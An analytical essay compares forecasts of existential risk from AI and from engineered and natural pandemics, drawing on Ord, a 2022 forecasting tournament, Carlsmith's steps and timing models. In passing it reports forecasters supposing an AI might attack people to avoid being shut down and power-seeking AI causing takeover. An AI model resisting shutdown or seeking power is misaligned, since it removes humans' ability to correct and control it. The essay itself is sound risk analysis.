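*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are meant only "to show the right order of magnitude". His estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times his estimate for natural ones, so he can still rank engineered pandemics as the greater risk. But his AI estimate is only three times the one for engineered pandemics, which is too close to rank the two firmly.

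In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) reviewed how the risks had changed. He thought COVID-19 had exposed weaknesses in global institutions but also spurred vaccine innovation, and that the public had become much more aware of the dangers of AI. People still mostly quote the 2020 estimates.

### The 2022 tournament

The economist Ezra Karger said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that Ord's figures were one person's forecasts, covering several fields that Ord knew less well than a specialist would. Karger helped run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts between June and October 2022. Participants gave their reasons and could earn money by persuading others.

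In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The AI figures come from a summary by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, and the pathogen figures from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The last row is a calculation.

| | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
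|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| AI as a multiple of all pathogens | 1.2 | 3.1 | 32 | 3.0 |

The AI row shows the answers of about 30 AI experts, while the pathogen rows show those of only seven experts on biological risk. Biology ranked below AI in every group of participants, so this mismatch doesn't explain the ranking.

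Superforecasters thought AI was barely more likely than pathogens to kill a tenth of humanity, but about 32 times as likely to kill nearly everyone. The experts thought AI was about three times as likely as pathogens to do either, which is also the ratio in Ord's estimates.

The two groups disagreed most about whether an engineered pathogen could kill everyone. Dividing the median extinction estimate by the median catastrophe estimate is a rough method, but it suggests that superforecasters expected about one in 80 catastrophes from engineered pathogens to end in extinction, while biorisk experts expected one in three. For AI, the shares were much closer, at 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts.

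Participants also forecast the chance that, by 2100, a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity (about 80 million people today) over a five-year period. Several teams used the historical record to estimate a 20% to 24% chance. The median forecast was 3.63% among superforecasters and 8.14% among biorisk experts, mostly because they expected medicine to keep improving. The simulation by Madhav and colleagues gives a 0.6% yearly chance of a pandemic with 100 million deaths, which would add up to about 37% by 2100 if that rate held. That is ten times the superforecasters' figure, despite the slightly larger death toll, so estimates vary widely even for natural pandemics.

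### Why AI ranked higher and few people changed their minds

Killing all but 5,000 people is extremely hard. Alexander points out that even the worst pandemic might miss some remote islands and isolated tribes, and suggests participants ranked AI highest for extinction because it could hunt down survivors.

The teams' written arguments partly support this. Some forecasters thought an AI system might attack people to avoid being shut down, or use up resources they needed to live, and that it would have to succeed only once. Others replied that the logistics would be extremely difficult, that people would defend themselves and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach everyone. The forecasters doubted that states or terrorist groups would have a motive to use biological weapons, because they can't aim a contagious disease and have other weapons that they can aim.

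But biological weapons were one of the ways some forecasters thought AI might cause a catastrophe, which may partly explain why AI ranked above pathogens.

Four months of discussion hardly changed participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants had been carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for their existing beliefs. Those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near term. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

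The format probably didn't help. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, wrote that the debate was spread over 59 questions and that he would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements. He met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, other participants complained about slow written exchanges with teammates they barely knew. One reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

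The announcement also reports that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates of the risks from biology and nuclear weapons. This suggests that some of the disagreement was about how fragile the world is in general. Arguments about AI alone would be unlikely to resolve that part of it.

A later project brought together people who were very worried about AI and people who weren't. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at about 0.1%, but they saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, over the next thousand years. The worried group put that chance at 40%.

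### Forecasts since the tournament

The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with the outcomes on 38 questions. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated AI's progress on three other tests, superforecasters by more than experts.

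This weakens one reason for a low estimate of AI risk, the belief that powerful AI is far away, but it doesn't show that such AI would kill anyone. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had no clear relationship to their estimates of long-term risk.

In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The median estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among AI experts. AGI by 2070 looks much more likely now than it did in 2022, so by the superforecasters' own reasoning, their original figure is probably too low.

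In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 2% if AI progress was slow up to 2030, and 10% if it was rapid. In the rapid scenario, the median estimate for such a catastrophe from any cause was 15%.

The median expert attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Together with the forecasts, these shares imply a risk of roughly 5% from all other causes in each scenario, although medians don't combine exactly. That 5% includes nuclear war as well as pandemics. AI would rank above pandemics in the rapid scenario even if pandemics accounted for the full 5%, but pandemics could rank higher in the slow scenario if they accounted for about half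 of it.

Other recent figures aren't comparable because they describe much smaller events or come from one person. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents a study in which 272 experts judged 24 risks. They gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single hurricane can cause losses that large.

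In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). That is more than three times the risk that the tournament's AI experts gave for the rest of the century. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) objects that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them.

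### Do the high estimates have enough support?

Thorstad had made much the same complaint about biology. He examined Ord's arguments and concluded that none led to the estimate of 1 in 30. Laboratory escapes show that accidents happen, but not that an accident could end civilisation. The highest death toll modelled in a thousand-page report on the risks of altering pathogens, which the US government commissioned in 2014, was 80 million. The Soviet bioweapons programme was enormous, but an expert Thorstad quotes thought it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

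Thorstad also disputes Ord's claim that the Aum Shinrikyo cult wanted to destroy humanity. He argues that even if it did, this would show only that some people have the motive, whereas Ord needed to show that advances in biotechnology would give such people the means. Thorstad thinks estimates of 1% to 3.3%, which are common in Ord's intellectual circle, need much stronger evidence.

He also criticises the figure for natural pandemics, saying that nobody believes 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. A commenter replied that this was the wrong test, because the next pandemic might be far deadlier than COVID-19. The commenter seems right. The test should be how many of 10,000 different natural pandemics would be existential catastrophes, which Ord doesn't estimate either.

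Another reply was that Ord's estimate covers the rest of the century. Amateur biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than it was in 2023, so a lack of evidence today doesn't prove safety. But this argument would support an estimate of 1 in 3,000 equally well, so it doesn't explain why the number should be 1 in 30.

Some evidence may also be deliberately kept out of public debate. Thorstad writes that he has struggled to get people to tell him what the threat is supposed to be, and the tournament's organisers didn't ask for written arguments about catastrophe or extinction from pathogens because they were wary of spreading dangerous information. This caution is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't judge how strong the unpublished arguments are.

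Thorstad argues persuasively that Ord's book doesn't justify its estimate of 1 in 30, but this doesn't establish a lower number. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction from engineered pathogens is about 330 times lower than Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe, partly because Ord also counts a collapse that leaves millions alive. The seven biorisk experts' estimate was closer to Ord's, at 1%, but the organisers had recruited some experts through groups concerned with existential risk.

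The same criticism applies to AI, at least in part. Fodor (2020) argued that Ord had greatly overestimated the risks from both AI and engineered pandemics. Fodor's estimate for AI, 0.0005% by 2120, is 20,000 times lower than Ord's. There is also no historical record of AI killing people on a large scale.

AI estimates do sometimes come with more explicit arguments. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided his into steps, which Hadshar summarises:

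| Carlsmith's step, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans strategically, at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 14%. Including further steps for whether the damage becomes permanent lowers the estimated risk of existential catastrophe to about 5%. Readers can identify which step they reject, which they can't do with Ord's discussion of engineered pandemics.

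However, the inputs are still judgments. Someone who halved all four of Carlsmith's percentages in the table would lower the final estimate by a factor of 16, from 5% to about 0.3%, which is close to the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100.

The sceptical case is also weaker for AI than for pandemics. Thorstad can point to centuries of epidemics, the biology of infection and a failed Soviet programme as evidence that it is hard to kill everyone with a disease. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems more capable than people. This lack of evidence should make high estimates of AI risk less convincing, but it also makes it hard to be confident in very low ones such as Fodor's.

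The wording of the question may matter as much as any of these arguments. According to a reader's comment on the announcement, when the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 10,000" instead of a percentage lowered estimates of extinction by a factor of a million. An institute staff member replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would change their estimates by a factor of a thousand, which is more than the gap between Ord and the superforecasters on engineered pathogens.

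### Counting the same catastrophe twice

Some pandemics would also be AI catastrophes, either because people used AI to cause them or because an AI system outside human control released the pathogen. Studies differ in how they count these cases.

In this invented example, the chances are for the whole century, and the five events can't overlap:

| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI takes over without using a pathogen | 2.0% |
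| AI outside human control causes a pandemic | 1.0% |
| People cause a pandemic that needed AI's help | 1.5% |
| People cause a pandemic without AI's help | 0.5% |
| A natural pandemic | 0.5% |

The total is 5.5%. Four reasonable ways of dividing it give very different comparisons:

| Counting rule | AI risk | Pandemic risk | AI as a multiple of pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk means loss of control | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.2 |
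| AI risk means anything that needed AI | 4.5% | 1.0% | 4.5 |
| Pandemic risk means any death from disease | 2.0% | 3.5% | 0.6 |
| Shared events count under both | 4.5% | 3.5% | 1.3 |

The underlying risks are the same in every row, but AI goes from less dangerous than pandemics to more than four times as dangerous. Combining studies that use different rules can introduce further errors. Adding the AI total from the second rule to the pandemic total from the third gives 8.0%, which counts the 2.5% of shared risk twice. Adding the AI total from the third rule to the pandemic total from the second gives only 3.0%, which leaves out the shared risk.

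Real estimates also depend on how catastrophes are classified. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* gives a 26% chance of a catastrophe related to AGI. Loss of control accounts for 9.1 percentage points, and the other 16.9 come from routes that include engineered pandemics and nuclear wars that AI makes worse. Counting all of those other routes under biology, war or some other heading would cut the AI total by nearly two thirds without changing their estimated likelihood.

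In its estimates for events that could precede an existential catastrophe, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) put biological weapons at 2.2% and unintentional biological or chemical disasters at 2.6%. One forecaster said that another category overlapped with AI, and was unsure where to count wars caused by AI.

Double counting can also occur within AI risk. The 272 experts in the MIT study put the probability of catastrophe at 21.5% from AI's dangerous capabilities and 21% from AI-enabled weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* notes that an AI able to produce a new biological agent belongs in both categories. Adding the two to get 42.5% would therefore count some of the same disasters twice.

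The tournament's figures may overlap too, since forecasters named biological weapons as one way AI could kill people. The biorisk experts may also have had AI in mind when they estimated a 1% chance that engineered pathogens would cause extinction. That would help explain why their overall estimates were so much higher than the superforecasters', even though the two groups gave fairly similar answers about laboratory escapes and attacks by people. The organisers didn't ask for a separate estimate of pandemics started by AI, so the size of the overlap is unknown.

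In the 2026 survey, some respondents thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others considered risks such as nuclear war and natural disease largely separate from AI. The first group would attribute nearly all future risk to AI, even if AI did not change the total. For example, if every laboratory uses AI by 2040, every laboratory accident will be loosely AI-related, including those that would have happened anyway.

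## Whether advanced AI could lower pandemic risk

AI might also prevent pandemics. Some people see a high baseline risk as a reason to build advanced AI sooner, because each year without it leaves humanity exposed to pandemics it could have stopped. They usually mean superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Building it could itself end in catastrophe, so the argument depends on how that one-time risk compares with the yearly risk of pandemics.

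### When waiting pays

Call the risk of catastrophe from launching superintelligence now R₀, and the risk from launching it after another year of safety work R₁. Let b be the yearly risk of catastrophe from other causes that a successful launch would remove. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 1 − R₀ with a launch now and (1 − b)(1 − R₁) with a launch in a year, so waiting is better if

R₀ − R₁ > b(1 − R₁).

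As a rule of thumb, waiting is worthwhile if a year of safety work lowers the AI risk by more than the year's background risk. The numbers in the table are invented.

| AI risk now | AI risk in a year | Background risk per year | Safe if launched now | Safe if launched in a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.1% | 90% | 90.9% | Wait |
| 10% | 9.95% | 0.1% | 90% | 89.96% | Launch |
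| 10% | 9% | 2% | 90% | 89.2% | Launch |

The AI risk starts at 10% in every row, but the best choice changes because it depends mostly on how fast that risk is falling. A 0.1% yearly risk takes about 105 years to add up to 10%. This doesn't show that launching now is worse for anyone who cares about the next century, because it compares launching now with never launching, and most people who want to wait don't want to wait forever.

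Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, calculates how long to wait before launching AGI. If the AI risk falls by 10% of its value each year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, it is best to launch when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. Someone who faces a higher background risk should accept a higher AI risk, so a government that puts its own chance of destruction at 1% a year would launch when the AI risk is about 9%, which is far too early for everyone else.

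In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower this by about one percentage point. Risks that build up steadily in the meantime, such as asteroids, nuclear war and natural pandemics, come to only about 0.003% a year on Ord's figures. On these estimates, delaying superintelligence for a year of research would reduce the risk from AI by about 300 times as much as it would add from these other sources.

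McAleese thought engineered pandemics and other dangerous new technologies were a much better reason to develop superintelligence quickly. Ord's risk estimates for these add up to about 8% for the century, close to his 10% for AI. If superintelligence came first, it might help humanity survive the other dangers. Otherwise, people might have to survive all of them before facing the risk from AI. But developing it sooner leaves less time to make it safe, which could cancel the gain. McAleese therefore preferred to change the order by slowing the dangerous technologies and speeding up the protective ones, an idea known as differential technological development.

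For pandemics alone, Ord's estimates imply a background risk of about 0.034% a year, nearly all of it from engineered pathogens. Developing advanced AI a year sooner would then lower the total risk only if the year of safety work given up would have cut a 10% AI risk by less than about 0.03 percentage points, to 9.97%. If the whole engineered risk were concentrated in one decade, the threshold would be about 0.3 points. The superforecasters' medians for extinction give a threshold of roughly 0.00015 points. Nobody knows how much a year of safety work achieves, but someone would have to be very pessimistic about it to favor hurrying to prevent extinction by disease.

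### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a much more favourable answer by counting ordinary deaths as well as extinction. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe for the people living in it.

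In his simplest model, people now have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful launch would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, giving them an average of about 1,400 years left. A failed launch would kill everyone immediately. If x is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the current 40, the limit would be 33%.

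Very little of this comes from pandemics. Madhav and colleagues estimate that natural respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, about 0.03% of the world's population, while a life expectancy of 40 years implies that 2.5% die each year from all causes. If superintelligence abolished these pandemics and changed nothing else, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 40.5, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 1.25%.

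The effect on timing is just as large. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best moment to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the AI risk. Suppose the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. With Bostrom's assumptions about longevity, people should launch at a risk of 18.6%, after about eight months. If the only benefit is the end of natural respiratory pandemics, they should wait until the risk is 0.24%, which takes about 42 years. Adding Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, and treating it as a chance that everyone dies, shortens the wait to about 35 years.

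Bostrom's case for developing superintelligence quickly is therefore mostly about ageing. He also mentions that superintelligence could counter new biological weapons, but his case is much weaker for readers who doubt that it would greatly extend life.

In his fuller models, the best plan is also less hasty than the 97% figure implies. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study a system capable of superintelligence, so it is often best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He thinks the pause should be short, partly because systems just below that level could spread the ability to make biological weapons. He also lists ways a badly run pause could backfire, such as driving research into secret military programmes, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

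The models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* count only people who are already alive. In a note to the online version, Bostrom explains that he had planned to analyse timing for someone who wants to minimise existential risk, but left that for later work "which might never get done". Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects strongly to this choice. He cares about future generations, and argues that most people's preferences are far from the purely self-interested ones the models assume. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

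Bostrom notes that the risk in the basic model can also stand for the share of humanity that dies at launch. On that reading, the model implies that it would be acceptable to kill 96% of people for certain so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to that, so average life expectancy can't be all that matters.

### Dickens's reply

All these calculations assume that AI lowers the background risk. Dickens (2026), in *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, argues that AI would raise the risk first. He accepts that a superintelligence with the right goals could shut down dangerous research or stop infections from spreading, but he expects AI to speed up biology in general before it is that powerful. He thinks nobody today understands biology well enough to create a disease that would kill everyone, but people probably will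 within a hundred years. If AI compresses that century of progress into a decade, they will reach that point by 2036.

This could happen even if every AI model refused to help with weapons. Dickens doubts that refusals are reliable and expects at least one company to implement them less well than the leader, but he calls these problems minor. He sees the spread of knowledge as the serious problem, because he thinks it is impossible to advance biology while keeping people ignorant of only the dangerous parts.

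He also thinks that full protection would require greater sacrifices than its supporters admit. As long as people can use advanced biology freely, some of them can misuse it. To rule that out, AI would have to do all the science, or a government would have to use AI to control everyone else. He therefore argues that AI cannot abolish the risk while humanity stays in charge.

Dickens argues that if AI went from speeding up biology to controlling everything within a few months, the shorter dangerous period would leave little time for anyone to misuse the new knowledge, but also little time to make the AI safe. He concludes that biological risk is lowest in the scenarios where the risk of an AI takeover is highest.

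Dickens argues persuasively that the yearly risk could rise for a while, but this doesn't settle whether the total risk would. He concedes that 2036 with AI might be no more dangerous than 2126 without it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, builds a theory on the distinction between yearly and total risk. In its model, each level of technology carries its own yearly risk. Faster progress brings the dangerous levels forward, but people spend less time at each, so the total risk falls.

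The result depends on what causes the danger. The table uses invented numbers for biological progress that would take a century at the usual pace or a decade with AI.

| What determines the risk | Total risk over a century | Total risk over a decade |
|---|---|---|
| The level of technology: 0.1% a year at either pace | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| The research itself: the same risk per discovery at either pace | 9.5% | 9.5% |
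| Lagging safeguards: 0.1% a year at the slow pace, 1.5% at the fast one | 9.5% | 14.0% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognise all three possibilities. The case for speed in their theory is strongest if governments respond well, because richer societies can afford to give up more for safety. In the 2024 version, they write that acceleration typically raises total risk only if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration contributes to the risk directly. In their December 2025 abstract, they add that standing still isn't safe if a risky technology already exists, which is also their main objection to earlier models.

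Dickens expects safeguards to lag, as in the last row, because officials would have a tenth of the time to notice each danger and respond. The response to COVID-19 makes such a lag easy to believe. The theory is also about technology accelerating in general, whereas AI might speed up the design of pathogens and vaccines much more than legislation or factory construction.

### Steering AI towards defence

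Readers of Dickens's post objected that he treats the speed of AI development as the only choice. One agreed with much of his analysis but suggested steering AI towards defence, for example by training models on data for detecting hazards and using them to detect early signs of biological threats. This reader expected such measures to provide a lot of extra time, though not an unlimited amount. Because monitoring could become oppressive, the reader also proposed letting outsiders verify that the systems detect only biological dangers.

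That suggestion also weakens the dilemma about control. Dickens asks what it would take to reduce the risk to zero, but removing four fifths of the yearly risk provides four fifths of the benefit in the formula, and synthesis screening or wastewater testing doesn't require anyone to run society. His point is stronger over very long periods, because even a remaining risk of 0.01% a year adds up to about 63% over 10,000 years. Anyone who hopes for a future that long needs nearly complete protection.

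Another objection was that AI would speed up the management of research as well as the research itself. A reader gave the example of cybersecurity, where Anthropic's Mythos model can find software flaws for both attackers and defenders. If defenders get the model first, even a short lead lets them fix the flaws before attackers can use them.

The comparison with software has limits. Another reader thought there were good reasons to expect defenders to win in cybersecurity, but not in biology. A company can send a software fix to a billion devices overnight, but protecting a billion people means making and delivering a billion doses. A lead of a few weeks could therefore be decisive for software but nearly useless for a vaccine. It might be more useful for detection, or for identifying existing drugs that work against a new disease.

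Some readers rejected Dickens's starting point. One guessed that even states with a modest budget, perhaps $100 million, had for decades been able to make a world-ending pathogen, and that none had done so because none wanted the world to end. If so, AI would mainly extend an existing ability to small groups. The reader also complained that Dickens's reasoning could have justified shutting down the internet in 1995, since it too sped up science and helped dangerous people find information and one another. The comparison is a fair test of whether the reasoning is consistent, but it doesn't refute Dickens, because the internet didn't threaten to compress a century of biology into ten years.

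### What AI has done so far

The best-tested example of AI helping in a pandemic is the use of baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis, to treat COVID-19. Researchers at the London company BenevolentAI picked it out in early February 2020, when they used the company's software to search for existing drugs that might work against the disease. A US government trial with more than 1,000 patients began on 8 May, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *BenevolentAI's Platform-Derived Hypothesis for COVID-19 Treatment Validated in NIAID Trial*. Patients who received baricitinib and the antiviral remdesivir recovered faster than those who received remdesivir alone.

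American regulators authorised the combination for emergency use that November, nine months after the original idea, according to BenevolentAI's announcement, *FDA grants Emergency Use Authorisation for baricitinib in hospitalised COVID-19 patients* (2020). In the trial, 5.1% of patients on baricitinib died, compared with 7.8% of the others. With about 500 people in each group, chance alone could have produced a gap of that size.

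Later trials produced clearer but less impressive results. BioSpace's *Data from Eli Lilly's COV-BARRIER trial shows baricitinib reduced deaths* reports a 38% fall in deaths, though the trial missed its main goal of reducing the share of patients who died or needed more help with breathing. The largest trial, RECOVERY, had 8,156 patients in Britain. Kresge (2022), in *Arthritis drug reduced risk of COVID deaths by 13%, U.K. study finds*, reported its result two years after BenevolentAI suggested the drug. University of Oxford's *New RECOVERY trial result* gives 513 deaths with baricitinib and 546 without it, a 13% reduction after adjusting for age (95% interval 2% to 23%).

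AI therefore helped to find a treatment that saved lives, and most proposed uses have no comparable result. It is hard to say how much credit AI deserves, because most RECOVERY patients were also taking steroids, which reduce inflammation too, so doctors might soon have tried baricitinib anyway. The example also does little to support the argument for hurrying towards superintelligence, because the software dates from 2020. If specialised tools can provide much of the protection, superintelligence would remove less additional risk, and waiting for it would do less harm.

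Evidence for other uses is thinner. The Belfer Center recommends an American system that would use AI to combine clinical records with genetic data and samples from wastewater and air, because health agencies often notice an outbreak only after it has begun to spread. It also says the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, is exploring the use of AI to run small automated vaccine plants near outbreaks. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina says AI could help speed up vaccine design, production and diagnosis, but she expects physical laboratory work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

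| Use of AI | Stage |
|---|---|
| Finding an existing drug for a new disease | Randomised trials confirmed that the drug reduces deaths |
| Combining health, wastewater and genetic data to detect outbreaks | The Belfer Center proposes a national system |
| Automated vaccine production near outbreaks | CEPI is exploring it |
| Faster vaccine design | Jetelina lists it as a possibility |

### From a design to a dose

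Baricitinib went from an idea to emergency use in nine months, which was unusually quick, because doctors already knew its side effects and factories already made it. The search took days or weeks at most, and nearly all the time went on organising trials, running them and reviewing the results. A new drug would take longer because, as the Belfer Center points out, an AI-designed medicine still has to be tested in animals and people.

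Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new vaccine takes one month to design, seven months to test, and six months to manufacture and distribute. If AI cut the design time to one day, people would get the vaccine after about 13 months instead of 14. Halving the time for manufacture and distribution would save three months.

Vaccine trials are slow because researchers have to wait until enough unvaccinated volunteers catch the disease, and greater intelligence would do little to shorten that wait. If researchers need 100 cases and 1% of the unvaccinated volunteers fall ill each month, a trial with 1,000 unvaccinated people takes about ten months, and one with 10,000 takes about a month. Governments could shorten trials by paying for bigger ones or by accepting weaker evidence, with or without AI. AI could still help by choosing vaccine candidates that are less likely to fail. A superintelligence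 might one day predict a vaccine's effects so well that trials became unnecessary, but regulators would first have to check many of its predictions against real trials.

Making and delivering the doses causes other delays. Factories need raw materials and trained staff, clinics need supplies, and people have to agree to be vaccinated. Better vaccine design also would not restore lost trust or funding. One reader who replied to Dickens argued that the United States is worse prepared for a pandemic than it was before COVID-19, because trust in health authorities has collapsed and budgets have shrunk.

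Earlier detection could help more, because outbreaks grow exponentially at first. If cases double every week, noticing an outbreak four weeks sooner leaves a sixteenth as many cases to contain. Tests of sewage and air don't need clinical trials, but their warning is useful only if officials act on it.

Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because treatments have to pass trials and then reach people around the world. But his models assume that the death rate falls as soon as superintelligence succeeds. Ignoring the delay matters much more for a pandemic, which can cause most of its deaths within two years, than for ageing, where a treatment that arrives ten years late would still help most of the people now alive.

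## What the comparison implies for priorities

A donor with $1 million, or a biologist choosing a job, needs to know how much risk another million dollars or another year of work would remove. The largest risk may not be the first priority, because plenty of people may already be working on it, or there may be little that anyone can usefully do about it yet.

### What one more dollar buys

Let D be the deaths a problem is expected to cause each year, x the yearly spending on it, and e the percentage by which those deaths fall when spending rises by 1%. Then, for a small increase in spending,

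deaths avoided per extra dollar = D × e ÷ x.

D is the importance of the problem, and e is its tractability, or how much it responds to effort. Dividing by x accounts for neglectedness, because a dollar adds proportionally more where little is being spent. 80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* is based on the same three considerations. Someone who cares mainly about extinction can use its probability for D instead of deaths.

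Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Current spending per year | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Fall in deaths from 1% more spending | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Deaths avoided by another $100 million | 100 | 500 |

Problem A is ten times as large and twice as tractable, but the extra money does five times as much good on problem B, because it raises spending there by a tenth, compared with a thousandth on A. B's advantage shrinks as its funding grows. If each further 1% increase in spending kept having the same effect, the next dollar would do equal good on either problem once spending on B reached about $4.6 billion. After that, a sensible funder would divide new money between them.

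Neglect alone is not a good reason to fund work on a problem, since people may be ignoring it because nothing works. The most important number to get right is therefore how much the funded work would reduce the risk. It is also the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe how many extinctions a research grant prevented.

### The cost of saving a year of life

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, tried to put numbers on biological risk. They started from a World Bank estimate that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years and would prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. They put the cost of a century of this protection at about $250 billion. The cost of saving one year of life is then

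C ÷ (N × L × R),

where C is the cost, N the number of events expected in a century, L the years of life lost in each, and R the share of the harm that the spending prevents. They set R at 20% for ordinary attacks but only 1% for extinction, which they thought stronger health systems would do much less to prevent.

| Event | Expected number per century | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|---|
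| Attack that kills 1 to 10 people | 100 | $25 million–$250 million |
| Attack that kills 100 to 1,000 | 10 | $2.5 million–$25 million |
| Attack that kills 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 | $250,000–$2.5 million |
| Extinction, from a 2008 survey | 0.0005–0.02 | $0.13–$5 |
| Extinction, from estimates of accidents and misuse in research | 0.0000016–0.00008 | $31–$1,600 |
| Extinction, extrapolated from past terrorism and wars | 0.00005–0.00014 | $18–$50 |

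Preventing extinction looks so cheap because the calculation includes everyone who would live if humanity survived. A population of 10 billion for another 1.6 million years comes to 16,000 trillion years of life. With future benefits discounted by 1% to 5% a year, the survey's estimates gave a cost of $770 to $52,000 per year of life, below the $100,000 that rich countries often consider reasonable for health care. The other two methods gave $110,000 to $16 million, above that threshold.

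The table leaves out events that kill more than 100,000 people but don't end humanity, including every pandemic like COVID-19. The same formula can be applied to these. In the simulation by Madhav and colleagues, natural respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, or 250 million in a century. If each death takes away 50 years of life, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume, and the spending prevents a fifth of the deaths, saving a year of life costs about $100.

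Even if the largest pandemics never happen, each prevented death saves only 20 years of life, and the spending prevents 1% of deaths instead of 20%, saving a year of life would cost about $16,000. Most rich countries would still consider that a bargain. The case for better health systems therefore doesn't depend on extinction estimates or on people who might live a million years from now.

Some measures are cheaper still. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie wrote, the office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year. The equivalent organisation for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million.

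### COVID-19 as a yardstick for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP because of a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so comparable spending might be worthwhile. Jones concedes that the analogy is limited, since the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

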